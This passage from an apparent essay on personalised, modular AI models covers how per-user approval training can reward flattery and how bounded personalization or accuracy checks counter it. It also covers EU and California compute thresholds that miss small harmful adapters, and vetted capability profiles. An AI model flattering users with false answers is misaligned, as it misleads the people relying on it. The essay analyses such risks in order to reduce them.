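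Flattery could develop without anyone intending it. If a service trains each user's module on that user's approval, and users approve of answers that agree with them, training will reward agreement. Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", in which the same safety limits apply to everyone and users' preferences shape the model only within those limits.

If a developer adds together scores for approval and accuracy, the total can favour a flattering answer over a true one. Suppose a flattering but false answer scores 9 for approval and 0 for accuracy, while a true one scores 6 and 2. The false answer wins, 9 to 8. If answers must first pass an accuracy check, the true one wins. Separate modules also let the developer ask the same factual question with the user's adapter on and off, to check that the facts stay the same even if the tone changes.

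### What the rules cover

A company that profits from persuasion has little reason to police itself. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban concerns what a system does, so it can apply to a fine-tuned model as well as the original.

Other rules depend on how much compute is used. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model usually takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. California's SB 53, also from 2025, counts a developer's later fine-tuning towards the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

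Small updates fall far below these limits. At the same compute per token, a third of the pretraining compute for Glarou and Jaggi's largest model would cover about 7 billion tokens, over 3,000 times as many as the attack on it needed. Compute thresholds are a reasonable way to find people building powerful models, but they work poorly for detecting dangerous adapters. Hosted providers' own checks currently do more to catch those.

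### Who should get which capabilities?

GRAM and REX let a developer offer versions of a model with and without knowledge of a dangerous subject. Supporters of this approach can appeal to least privilege, the security principle that each user should have only the access they need. If a customer's version has no virology module, neither a clever prompt nor a stolen password can switch it on.

Supporters also argue that such profiles can widen access. A developer with only one version of a model may have to refuse a vaccine laboratory's questions because answering them for everyone would be too risky. *Palette* (2026) addresses this with adapters that each relax refusals in one authorised subject. Training keeps the model's internal activity close to the original on other subjects, so that a developer can add several adapters for the same customer.

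Critics can object that vetting favours people with institutions behind them, because a university laboratory can prove what it does more easily than an independent researcher or a student in a poor country. Removal can also harm people who never wanted the dangerous part, as the drop in medical scores after REX showed. Users may not notice this harm. They can tell from a refusal that the company is withholding something, but a model without the module may just give a worse answer, which they could mistake for the best it can do.

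In its list of retiring models, OpenAI tells users of one cybersecurity model to switch to "the most capable cyber model available to you", so what a customer can use already depends on the company's judgement. A company may turn someone down without giving a reason or a way to appeal.

A service could address some of these objections by showing users which modules are off, publishing test scores for each profile, giving reasons for refusing access and letting an outside body hear appeals. Unequal access is harder to fix because any vetting will favour some applicants.

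Much of the disagreement about profiles depends on what the developer would do without them. Profiles reduce access if the developer would otherwise give everyone the full model, but they expand it for some people if the developer would otherwise refuse the whole subject to everyone. In either case, the developer has to keep the full version on a server it controls, since anyone who downloads it can keep every module switched on.
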